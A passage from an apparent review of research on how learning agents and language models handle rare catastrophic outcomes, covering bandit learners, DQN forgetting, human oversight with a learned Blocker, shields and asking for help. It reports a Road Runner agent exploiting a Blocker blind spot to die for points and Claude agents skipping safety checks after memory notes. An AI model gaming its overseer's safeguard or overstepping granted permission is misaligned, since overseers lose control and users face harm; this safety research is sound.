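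Denrell proves that the constant-step rule above has the same bias if the initial estimate is correct and better early results lead to more sampling. For plain averages, the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. When payoffs are normally distributed, even learners who take sample size into account and update exactly as probability theory requires mostly end up with estimates that are too low. Their errors still average out to zero because the minority who overestimate are off by more.

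Rare losses can reverse this imbalance. Every learner's estimate is too high until its first loss, and when losses are rare, most learners go a long time without one. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) gives a formal theory that covers both cases. In this theory, a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to an equally good gamble with symmetric payoffs, even if its method of learning is optimal. If the gamble's payoffs include rare large losses, the learner can come to seek risk instead. The theory also implies that seeing the payoffs of options not taken increases risk taking, as it does in the table.

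*Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk* simulates managers' behaviour and finds a similar pattern for losses. In the long run, agents that learn from experience weakly prefer options with more downside risk.

Human experiments show that neglect of rare outcomes and the hot stove effect can work against each other. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto make 400 choices in each of three problems with partial feedback. In one problem, they chose between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, where the rare outcome is zero. Neglecting the zero favours the gamble, while the hot stove effect favours the sure 3. The students gambled 48% of the time, compared with 63% in the 2003 experiment by Barron and Erev. In another problem, they chose between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 32. Both forces favour the sure 3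 in this case, and the students gambled only 22% of the time.

Students varied widely around the 48% average. Eight of the 42 chose the better gamble less than 5% of the time, and five chose it more than 90% of the time. Giving up on the gamble after an early zero would explain the low group, although a few of those students may just have preferred certainty. Fujikawa notes that the clearest signs of underweighting have come from experiments with full feedback, which removes the hot stove effect.

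Other experiments cast doubt on how strong the hot stove effect is in people. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert used gambles whose odds change over time and found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. When Barron and Erev offered a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, people with partial feedback still chose it most of the time. A person may retry a seemingly bad option out of curiosity, which an algorithm that always follows its estimates cannot do, so the effect should be strongest in algorithms that explore little.

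### A theorem about learned risk aversion

The worked example uses a constant step size, so its results might be due to recency alone. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that a related preference emerges in an ε-greedy learner that keeps a plain average for each action, which weights old and recent payoffs equally. The learner's exploration rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that it never stops exploring. It chooses among a fixed set of actions, the best of which pays a guaranteed amount. Any other action with the same average payoff has payoffs spread symmetrically around that amount. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that the learner picks the guaranteed action approaches 1.

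The algorithm avoids risk because of the same difference in speed that produced the table, although nobody designed it to. Suppose one lever always gives 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner's preference depends on the running total from the second lever. While the total is positive, the learner pulls that lever in almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls back to zero. Once the total is negative, the learner pulls the lever only when exploring, so the total can remain negative for a very long time. As exploration declines, these negative periods come to fill nearly all of the rounds.

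Haupt and Narayanan analyse two corrections. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action at the time. A reward from an action that the learner had a 1% chance of choosing then counts ten times as much, so an action's total changes in larger steps when the learner rarely chooses it. This makes the learner choose equally often between two equally good actions, one of which has a certain reward, if it explores enough. In simulations, however, the correction failed when there was a third action or too little exploration, and dividing by the full probability, which removes the bias from the estimates, produced a learner that sought risk.

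The other correction adds a bonus to the estimate of each action:

ρ√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the learner has taken the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus grows while the learner neglects an action, so the learner eventually tries it again. With a large enough ρ, this works for any number of equally good actions.

Both corrections are meant to remove risk avoidance, which makes sense in the cases that worry the researchers, such as lenders turning down applicants with uneven credit histories. If an action is catastrophic, however, the bonus would lead the learner to try it again, and the trials that restore risk neutrality might include further catastrophes.

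The theorem assumes symmetric payoffs, but a rare catastrophe makes payoffs highly asymmetric. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, risk aversion also appears with exponentially distributed rewards, but these are skewed the other way, with occasional large gains. They also tested a risky action that was slightly better than the certain one. The learner avoided it for a long time, although this kind of learner must eventually find the better action.

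A lever that pays 1 in 99% of pulls and loses 99 in the other 1% is worth 0 on average, like the coin-flip lever, but its losses usually take much longer to appear. Half of all learners get a bad first result from the coin flip and turn away. Only 1% get a bad first result from the other lever, and 61% have still seen only gains after 50 pulls. When the loss comes, it lowers the learner's average so much that recovery takes dozens more gains, which the learner now gets only by exploring. The argument about speed doesn't seem to depend on symmetry, so these learners probably become risk-averse eventually. But if a loss occurs once in 10,000 tries, learners stay confident for 10,000 tries on average and become cautious too late to prevent the first loss.

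A designer can make a learner more cautious by changing its update rule. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) pass the prediction error through a function u, so the rule becomes Q ← Q + αu(r − Q). They show that this changes the effective weight of probabilities as well as rewards, which lets the method imitate the distorted probability weights of prospect theory. One simple choice of u multiplies negative prediction errors by 1 + κ and positive ones by 1 − κ. In the worked example with full feedback, κ = 0.5 increases the recovery time after a loss of 200 from 29 updates to 67, and the learner favours the bad action about half the time instead of three quarters. This is an improvement, but a risk-averse learner still forgets a rare loss if its memory is short.

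### When the catastrophe ends the episode

In all of these examples, the learner faces the same choice after a loss as before it. Many real catastrophes cut off what would have come next. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that plans with this in mind and knows all the odds. The agent has a stock S of something like money, and its reward at each step is the change in the stock. If the stock falls to zero, the agent is ruined and can never act again. The best plan satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next position:

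V(S) = max E[r + βV(S′)]

S′ is the next level of the stock, the maximum is over the available actions, and β = 0.95 is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the main growth example, a safe action adds 1 to the stock. A gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and removes 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent that looks only one step ahead should always gamble. The optimal agent gambles when its stock is large but plays safe when the stock is 30 or less, because a single loss would then ruin it. Ruin carries a penalty of 100 and forfeits future gains, which are worth about 102 to an agent far from danger.

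In a declining environment, the pattern reverses. The safe action loses 16 each time, and the gamble loses 18 on average but gains 30 with probability 0.4. The optimal agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest to ruin, where the safe action would ruin it anyway and a win would delay ruin. In all 69 declining environments Chen examined, the best action closest to ruin was to gamble.

An observer who considered only the immediate payoffs would see caution about gains and recklessness about losses, a pattern prospect theory attributes to human psychology. But this agent weighs every probability correctly and neither likes nor dislikes risk. When the agent in the growth example is far from ruin, a loss reduces the value of its position by about 2.2 times as much as a win increases it, which is close to a common estimate of loss aversion in people. Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behaviour,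 and the model doesn't include distorted probability weights. Mirrored gambles can therefore mislead as a test of AI agents if the agent's position carries over from one gamble to the next. In that case, an agent close to failure may gamble because it has no other way to avoid failing.

Chen also tested whether a learner could find these policies without knowing the odds. Q-learning extends the update rule by adding the discounted value of the best next action to the reward:

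Q(S, a) ← Q(S, a) + α[r + β max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, a)]

The learner used α = 0.01, acted at random half the time, and trained for 500,000 episodes. Each episode started from a random level of the stock and ended at ruin or after 2,000 steps. The learner's values had a correlation of 0.98 with the optimal values in the growth example and 1.00 in the declining one. It learned to play safe near ruin in the growth example and to gamble there in the declining one.

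These conditions helped the learner. The gamble lost 35% of the time in one example and 60% in the other, so the last 100 tries, roughly the memory of a learner with α = 0.01, contained at least 35 losses on average. If the same learner had full feedback on the shortcut with its 1-in-10,000 loss, it would favour the shortcut about 95% of the time. The random starts also repeatedly placed the learner close to ruin, where it could gather evidence that a cautious agent would otherwise rarely see.

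The learner also kept its estimates when ruin ended an episode, and used them in the next one. In a simulator, an agent can learn about a fatal mistake by making it thousands of times. After deployment, the first such mistake may destroy the system or cause the harm that training was supposed to prevent, and the agent may have no chance to apply what it learned.

Ending the episode also affects how large the loss appears to be. The update has no next position to evaluate, so the designer has to assign a value to the end, such as the −100 in the growth example. If the designer assigns no value, the agent loses only the rewards it would have collected later. For an agent that earns 1 per step with β = 0.95, those are worth about 19. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing them reduces its expected reward by less than 0.002 per step, so the best plan accepts the risk in return for almost any benefit,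 no matter how much damage the catastrophe does to everyone else. If the agent instead receives −1 per step, as when a designer penalises slowness, ending the episode saves it about 19, so the catastrophe leaves it better off.

Even then, the learner has one advantage over larger systems. Its table has a separate entry for each action in each position, so its estimate for a dangerous action doesn't change until the agent takes that action again. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so training on safe experience can change its estimate for a dangerous one.

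## Deep reinforcement learning agents that repeat catastrophes

A table of values needs too many entries when an agent's input is, for example, the pixels of a video game, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the current state as input and outputs an estimated value Q for each action. As in Q-learning with a table, training moves each estimate towards a target y, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

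Because all the estimates share the network's weights, training on a safe state s changes the estimate for a dangerous state d by approximately

ΔQ(d) ≈ α(y − Q(s)) × ∇Q(s)·∇Q(d)

The last term measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. In a table it is zero.

New penalties correct this drift while the agent still has accidents, but they stop once it learns to avoid the danger. DQNs usually train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. If the buffer holds a million steps and the network draws 32 of them at every step, a single accident comes up about 32 times before it leaves the buffer. A larger buffer only delays its removal, and if the buffer keeps everything, accidents become a shrinking share of it. Eventually the estimate can drift so far that the agent tries the dangerous action again.

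Unlike the shortcut, which causes a loss once in 10,000 tries, the dangerous action here may cause a loss every time. The loss is rare in the data only because the agent avoids the action.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, first released in 2016) shows the effect in a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill has a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some noise. The reward equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right below a certain height and left above it.

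The DQN soon learned to avoid falling. With further training, however, it began to walk right all the time, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to the shape of the reward. In safe play, a higher position always earns more reward, and the network presumably extended that pattern past the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

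Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The fear model learns to tell them apart from batches drawn half from each buffer, so danger always makes up half of its training data. It outputs F(s′), the estimated probability that the next state s′ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The DQN's target then becomes

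y − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, with a warning distance of five steps and λ = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Five steps were too few in Cart-Pole, where the fear model sometimes detected danger only when the agent could no longer save the pole, so the researchers used 20. They also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. It increased rewards in all three, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as it did without the fear model, perhaps because it was sacrificing them to gain points.

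Forgetting may not have been the whole problem. If it were, replaying catastrophic states more often should have helped, but when the researchers tried this, the network did no better than the plain DQN. Their algorithm also subtracts λ when an episode ends, whereas the plain DQN loses only future rewards when it falls. The fear model's advantage could therefore come partly from a larger penalty for falling.

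### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) provides a better test, because in two of its three games the penalty for a catastrophe exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

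For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. With this oversight, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

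For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalties but were not blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. Space Invaders is weak evidence of forgetting because the program capped all rewards in that game at +1 and −1, which hid the size of the penalty.

To find the cause in Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was active. They either let learning continue or set the learning rate to zero, and had the agent either sample actions from its policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one.

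| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per 1,000 episodes, learning continues | Attempts per 1,000 episodes, learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

Random choice can't be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued made things worse. One possible reason is that an agent that chooses at random sometimes tries a bad action while that action's probability is still low, and the penalty corrects the drift toward it early. An agent that always takes the most probable action gets no correction until the bad action has become the most probable one.

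The researchers also found that, after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The agent could therefore go from practically never causing a catastrophe to causing one within a few tries. Stopping training fixes this probability at its current value, so a designer who freezes an agent before release needs to test that exact version.

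Human oversight also takes longer as the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes. The total time is the number of seconds per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the examples at that rate would take 110 days, and at one in 10,000 it would take 11 days.

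The Blocker can also fail. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the first level and score more points. After 16 million frames, one agent found a spot at the top of the screen where an early Blocker did not detect the danger, and began dying there for the extra points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

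### A table of past disasters

Another way to prevent forgetting is to store a list of dangerous actions outside the network. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) propose a program that records in a table each action that a person blocks. The person can stop watching once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) build such a table without a person to block the first attempt. Their method, ShieldPPO, adds the table to PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies. Each catastrophe happens once, and the program then sets the probability of the action that caused it to zero in that state.

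ShieldPPO was tested in a grid where the reward for reaching a goal is 10 and the penalty for stepping in lava is 1,000. About 94% of episodes contain no lava. The agents can't see the lava and receive only a code for the current layout, so they can't generalise from one hazard to another. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, and it was the only method that learned the best policy quickly. All the other methods repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best policy about ten times faster than when each kept its own.

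Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that repeated large penalties caused this. A network can therefore either forget a danger or become too cautious about it, and which happens may depend on how often it receives the penalty early in training.

ShieldPPO assumes that states are discrete, that the catastrophic actions fit in memory, and that the agent learns which action caused each catastrophe. The last assumption is often unrealistic because the fatal mistake may come long before the harm, as when a driver enters a bend too fast. The assumption of discrete states fails in the physical world, where exactly the same situation hardly ever recurs. A classifier can generalise across similar situations, but it can also make mistakes, as the Blocker did.

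Banning an action after one disaster makes sense if the action always leads to disaster. But when the outcome depends on chance, the ban ignores how likely disaster is, as Ameloot's rule in the previous section does.

### Whether forgetting is underweighting

An agent that forgets a catastrophe acts as if that catastrophe were less likely than it is. This is not underweighting in the strict sense, because the network can no longer use what happened, even if the training log still records it.

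The Pong agent also behaves differently from one that consistently gives a loss too little weight. It averages 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes, but it has long periods of near-perfect avoidance and others of serious risk. Simple learners that weight recent outcomes heavily go through a similar cycle, but they forget the loss as they see newer outcomes of the same action. A network can forget it while training on completely different situations.

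Underweighting a catastrophe and forgetting it require different remedies. An agent that gives a loss half its proper weight will behave correctly if the designer doubles the penalty. A larger penalty may delay forgetting, but the Pong agent forgot even though its penalty was bigger than its best possible score. An agent that forgets needs reminders, protection for the relevant network weights, or an outside safeguard.

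The evidence that forgetting causes the swings in Pong is strong but incomplete, because setting the learning rate to zero stops every kind of instability in training, including kinds unrelated to lost information. A more direct test would be to keep the learning rate unchanged, put old penalties back into the training data, and check whether the swings stop.

### Whether newer methods still forget

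Recent work confirms that neural networks forget, but offers less evidence about catastrophes. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting as the information a learner loses when it updates, whether or not its performance drops. They found it in every deep learning setting they tested, including reinforcement learning, and proved that exact Bayesian updating avoids it. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in a network's value estimates cause unintended changes in its policy, and vice versa, and offers a method that reduces both.

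*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test. A simulated robot arm performed a series of household tasks and received a penalty for tipping over a coffee mug. One of the training methods, CPO, is designed to keep the average safety penalty below a limit. CPO's safety violations spiked when the task changed from a faucet to a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They spiked again when the button task returned.

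The first spike could just mean that the arm hadn't yet learned to press a button without hitting the mug. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised that task. The group's earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), also found that CPO forgot more than a method designed for changing tasks.

Coursey and colleagues avoided the spikes with Safe EWC, which penalizes each violation in the reward and limits changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. But it completed only 14% of tasks, against 85% for CPO, so it may be safer partly because it does less. Some other safety methods forgot less than CPO but also completed few tasks. These experiments show that a network can lose safe behavior it has learned when its task changes, but they don't cover rare disasters, since violations were common and the methods were designed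 only to limit them on average.

The evidence for language models is more encouraging. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on new tasks using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The model performed almost as well as before on unrelated benchmarks after reinforcement learning, but substantially worse after supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern across several models and datasets.

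Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original policy because it trains on the model's own outputs. But outputs the model already avoids rarely appear in that training, so it gets little further training against them. The researchers tested general skills, and those scores could miss a change in one rare action.

Their best predictor of forgetting, the KL divergence, has the same limitation. It measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones on the new task. If the probability of a disastrous action rose a millionfold in some situation, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, the divergence there would increase by only about 0.001. None of these studies tracks the probability of one catastrophic action through continued training, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong, so it is unknown whether that probability swings similarly in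 large language models.

### Asking for help before the first disaster

An agent that remembers everything still has no record of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It may get stuck with low reward if it tries one, but it may miss the high reward if it tries neither.

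One solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by multiplying together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

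The problem becomes easier if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation also works in similar ones. The agent can then follow what it has learned and ask for help when its situation is too different from those in which the mentor demonstrated the action it would take. Over time, both its total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible actions.

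The guaranteed decline in how often the agent asks questions can be extremely slow. If one number describes each situation, the main term in the bound on the rate of asking halves when the agent runs 64 times as long. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, halving that term takes a run about 4 trillion times as long. The bound covers the worst case, so a real agent might do much better.

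The mentor must also know about the danger. Abel and colleagues show that a mentor whose value estimates are off by at most δ can block every action more than 4δ worse than the best one, without blocking the best. The shortcut with a 1-in-10,000 loss is about 1 point worse than the safe route, so the guarantee covers it only if δ is below 0.25. The mentor must therefore know the probability of the loss to within about 1 in 80,000. A mentor who had learned about the shortcut only by using it would need a huge number of tries to estimate the probability that precisely.

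Language models can ask for confirmation without special training, but Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that memory can make them less likely to ask. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agents wrote notes for later sessions. The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks in which a check would have revealed a problem.

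Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the task type. Both models had just shown that they could recognise when to check, so the notes must have changed how they applied that ability.

Many of the notes stated permission for one chore as a general rule. But the agents also became less careful when they received the original conversation instead of a note, skipping the check in 10% to 60% of episodes. Screening notes for overly broad wording would therefore not be enough, and Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth did not reliably predict how often an agent acted unsafely.

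## Language models choosing repeatedly from feedback

Continued training can erase what a network has learned about a danger. A language model that learns only from its context avoids this problem as long as the record of a loss stays in its prompt, but that record may still have little influence on its choices. Horowitz and Plonsky tested this by giving two language models and 110 people the kind of repeated gamble psychologists use.

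The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both low-cost models from 2024. Each agent chose between options A and B 100 times without knowing the odds, and saw the payoffs of both options after every choice. In each task, 40 agents per model played in an ordinary conversation, with earlier rounds kept as past messages. Another 40 per model received the complete list of past choices and payoffs in every new prompt.

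In one task, option A always gives 0, while option B gives 1 with 90% probability and otherwise loses 10. B resembles the dangerous shortcut on a small scale, and it loses 0.1 per round on average. The models chose B in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and on how it received its history, while people chose it in 71%.

The mirror task reverses the signs, so B usually loses 1 but gains 10 one time in ten. B is now worth choosing, but the models chose it in only 14% to 49% of rounds and people in 28%. As with the shortcut and the detour, a taste for risk can't explain both results.

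The 49% came from GPT-4o mini in conversation, where 92% of the agents' choices matched a mechanical rule of keeping the same option after a positive payoff and switching after anything else. In the mirror task, only the rare 10 is positive, so an agent following this rule would switch options nearly every round and choose the gamble about 53% of the time. The 49% therefore may not mean that the agents treated the rare gain more fairly.

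### Copying the last winner

Horowitz and Plonsky compared the language models' choices with those produced by two other rules. One rule picks whichever option paid more in the previous round, and the other picks the option with the higher average payoff over all previous rounds.

In the rare-loss task, the copier gambles in about 90% of rounds, because that is how often the gamble beats the safe option. The averager gambles only while losses make up fewer than one in eleven of the outcomes so far. That allows at most one loss in 20 outcomes, which has a probability of 39%, and at most nine in 100, which has a probability of 45%. The language models gambled far more often than the averager would.

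| Who chose | Took the rare-loss gamble | Matched the copier | Match expected if the last round had no influence | Matched the averager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 81% | 69% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 85% | 94% | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 98% | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 91% | 76% | 43% |
| People | 71% | 67% | 67% | 46% |

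Anyone who gambles often will match the copier in many rounds by chance, and the fourth column corrects for this. Someone who gambles in 74% of rounds regardless of the last outcome would match the copier in 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or 69%, of rounds. The models matched it 12 to 16 percentage points more often than expected from their gambling rates alone. People matched it exactly as often as expected, so copying the last winner can't be why they gambled.

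Another task suggests that the models' habit has little to do with rarity itself. Option A pays 6 in half of the rounds, and B pays 9 in the other half. B pays 1.5 more per round on average but wins only half the time. The models chose B in 50% to 61% of rounds, and people chose it in 65%. In conversation, every choice by both models matched the copier's. A copier favours the option that wins most often, even when a rare loss makes that option worse on average.

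In the update rule for simple learners, copying corresponds to a step size of 1. The learner then returns to an option as soon as it sees one good outcome from it, whether it lost 10 or 20,000 there. With full feedback, a copier would take the shortcut with the 1-in-10,000 loss in 99.99% of rounds. But the models didn't follow the rule perfectly, and Horowitz and Plonsky didn't vary the size of the loss, so a much larger loss might have kept the models away for longer.

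### One round of caution

When the gamble lost 10, the models rarely took it in the next round. By the second round after the loss, they took the gamble almost as often as if the loss had never happened. This was true even of agents with the full list, including the loss, in their prompt.

People reacted quite differently. After gambling and losing, 67% gambled again, compared with 78% after gambling and winning. After playing safe, 58% switched to the gamble if they had seen it lose, compared with 48% if they had seen it win. People gambled most often three rounds after a loss and became more cautious only later. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this rise and fall to a search for patterns in the outcomes. Szollosi and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why people who overestimate a loss gamble anyway.

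The models' reliance on recent outcomes is harder to explain. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that it comes from training on next-word prediction, since the latest sentences in a conversation are usually the best guide to the next one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B in round 15 of repeated games. A small classifier could recover the opponent's moves from this activity most easily for the first and last rounds, and least easily for the middle ones. A loss in the middle of a long record might therefore be harder for such a model to use. However, the ease of recovering a move doesn't show how much the move influenced the model's choice.

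### Models that stick with an early choice

Some newer models show the opposite fault, switching too rarely. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. The models answered with one character and saw only the result for the planet they chose. When both planets had gold 25% of the time, models at the least random output setting switched planets after only 3% to 9% of the choices that found none. In at least 90% of runs, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time.

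Wang and colleagues fitted a learning rule to the choices and found average step sizes between 0.09 and 0.33, depending on the model and condition, far below the copier's value of 1. But finding nothing is milder than losing something, so the models might have switched more readily after a loss.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports similar lock-in when agents repeatedly chose which of two other agents to give a task to. They usually settled on one within the first few of 50 rounds and kept choosing it, even when it was the worse one. Such an agent would have trouble learning from a rare loss. The dangerous option will almost certainly do well in the first few rounds, and if the agent commits to it then, later evidence may not make it switch.

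A model's habits can also vary with the task. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o kept switching choices after failures and missed the larger pattern in the rewards. The safest conclusion is that several models have followed different crude rules instead of weighing all their past results.

### Models that avoided the bad decks

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much better learning in the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test. Players choose among four decks of cards, which the researchers presented as treasure chests. Each choice brings a reward and sometimes a penalty, and players see only the result of the deck they chose.

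Decks A and B give higher rewards but lose points overall, while C and D give lower rewards and gain points overall. Over ten draws, A and C each bring five small penalties, and B and D each bring one large penalty. Deck B is the closest match to Horowitz and Plonsky's rare-loss gamble because it gives a high reward with no penalty on nine draws out of ten but loses points overall.

The researchers compared five models with 120 people over 80 rounds, and all five models scored better than the people. The table shows choices in the last ten rounds.

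| Player | A or B (lose overall) | C (gains overall, frequent penalties) | D (gains overall, rare penalties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 40% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 4% | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 58% | 39% |

Four of the models had almost completely stopped choosing the losing decks. They chose deck B, the rare-loss gamble, less than 5% of the time, even if it accounted for all their remaining losing choices.

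Decks C and D pay equally well on average. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, which could mean that they gave its rare penalty too little weight or that they disliked frequent penalties. The other two models preferred C, the opposite of what underweighting predicts.

Li and colleagues then fitted a model of memory and penalty sensitivity to the choices. In each round, the value E of every deck shrinks by a factor A, and the chosen deck's value changes by u, the subjective value of its result:

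E ← A × E + u

They call A a learning rate, but in this formula a higher A means slower forgetting. The average was 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the five language models. At those rates, ten rounds after a penalty, 3% of its influence remains for a typical person, 21% for GPT-4o and 37% to 88% for the other models. This is the opposite of the recency that Horowitz and Plonsky found. However, E is a running total, so it also grows when a player keeps drawing from a good deck, and some of the apparent long memory could just be a tendency to repeat choices.

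The subjective value of a loss of size x is −λxᵅ, where λ measures the reaction to losses relative to gains and α measures sensitivity to size. The value of λ was 0.59 for the median person and between 1.17 and 1.87 for every model except GPT-4o, which did not differ significantly from people. With the average values of α, a penalty ten times larger counts about twice as much for people and about seven to nine times as much for the models. These models therefore seem to have responded to the size of a penalty as well as to whether it occurred.

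### When the odds are stated

Li and colleagues' second experiment was the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players are told the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players see how many boxes are each colour, guess the colour of the box with the coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points.

Li and colleagues report that all five models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were, and did so more strongly than people. They estimated this with a formula that turns r, the true probability of a colour, into an effective probability. Leaving out a term for colour preference, it is:

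rᵅ / (rᵅ + (1 − r)ᵅ)

At α = 1, the probability is unchanged. The average α was 2.9 for people and 4.3 to 5.0 for the language models. The fit capped α at 5. Taken literally, these averages mean that people treated a 10% chance as about 0.2%, and the models treated it as less than 0.01%.

The models' high α may reflect good choices rather than neglect of unlikely outcomes, because the same formula also predicts which colour a player will pick. Always picking the likelier colour maximises expected value, and the fit gives a player who does this a high α. The models nearly always picked the likelier colour, while people sometimes picked the other one.

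The bets don't clearly show neglect either. Whenever one colour is more likely than the other, the largest bet has the highest expected value. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points at all odds, which is close to maximising expected value, although losing a 95% bet leaves a player with almost nothing. Gemini usually bet less than 30%, and GPT-4o generally less than 50%. People bet more as the odds improved, but most of the models changed their bets little.

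### Why the two experiments disagree

Li and colleagues found good learning, and Horowitz and Plonsky did not. Access to past outcomes can't explain the difference, because some of Horowitz and Plonsky's agents also had the complete list of past outcomes in every prompt. But the studies differ in several other ways, and no model was tested in both.

Li and colleagues asked each model to write its reasons before choosing. Horowitz and Plonsky required a one-character answer, so their models couldn't add up past payoffs in writing. Choosing whichever option did best in the last round takes no arithmetic, so a model that has to answer immediately may default to it.

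The models also differed in ability. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are smaller relatives of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues found to be closer to maximising expected value than conversational models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also avoided the losing decks, and they aren't reasoning models. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), small open models learned the Iowa task at only about a human pace.

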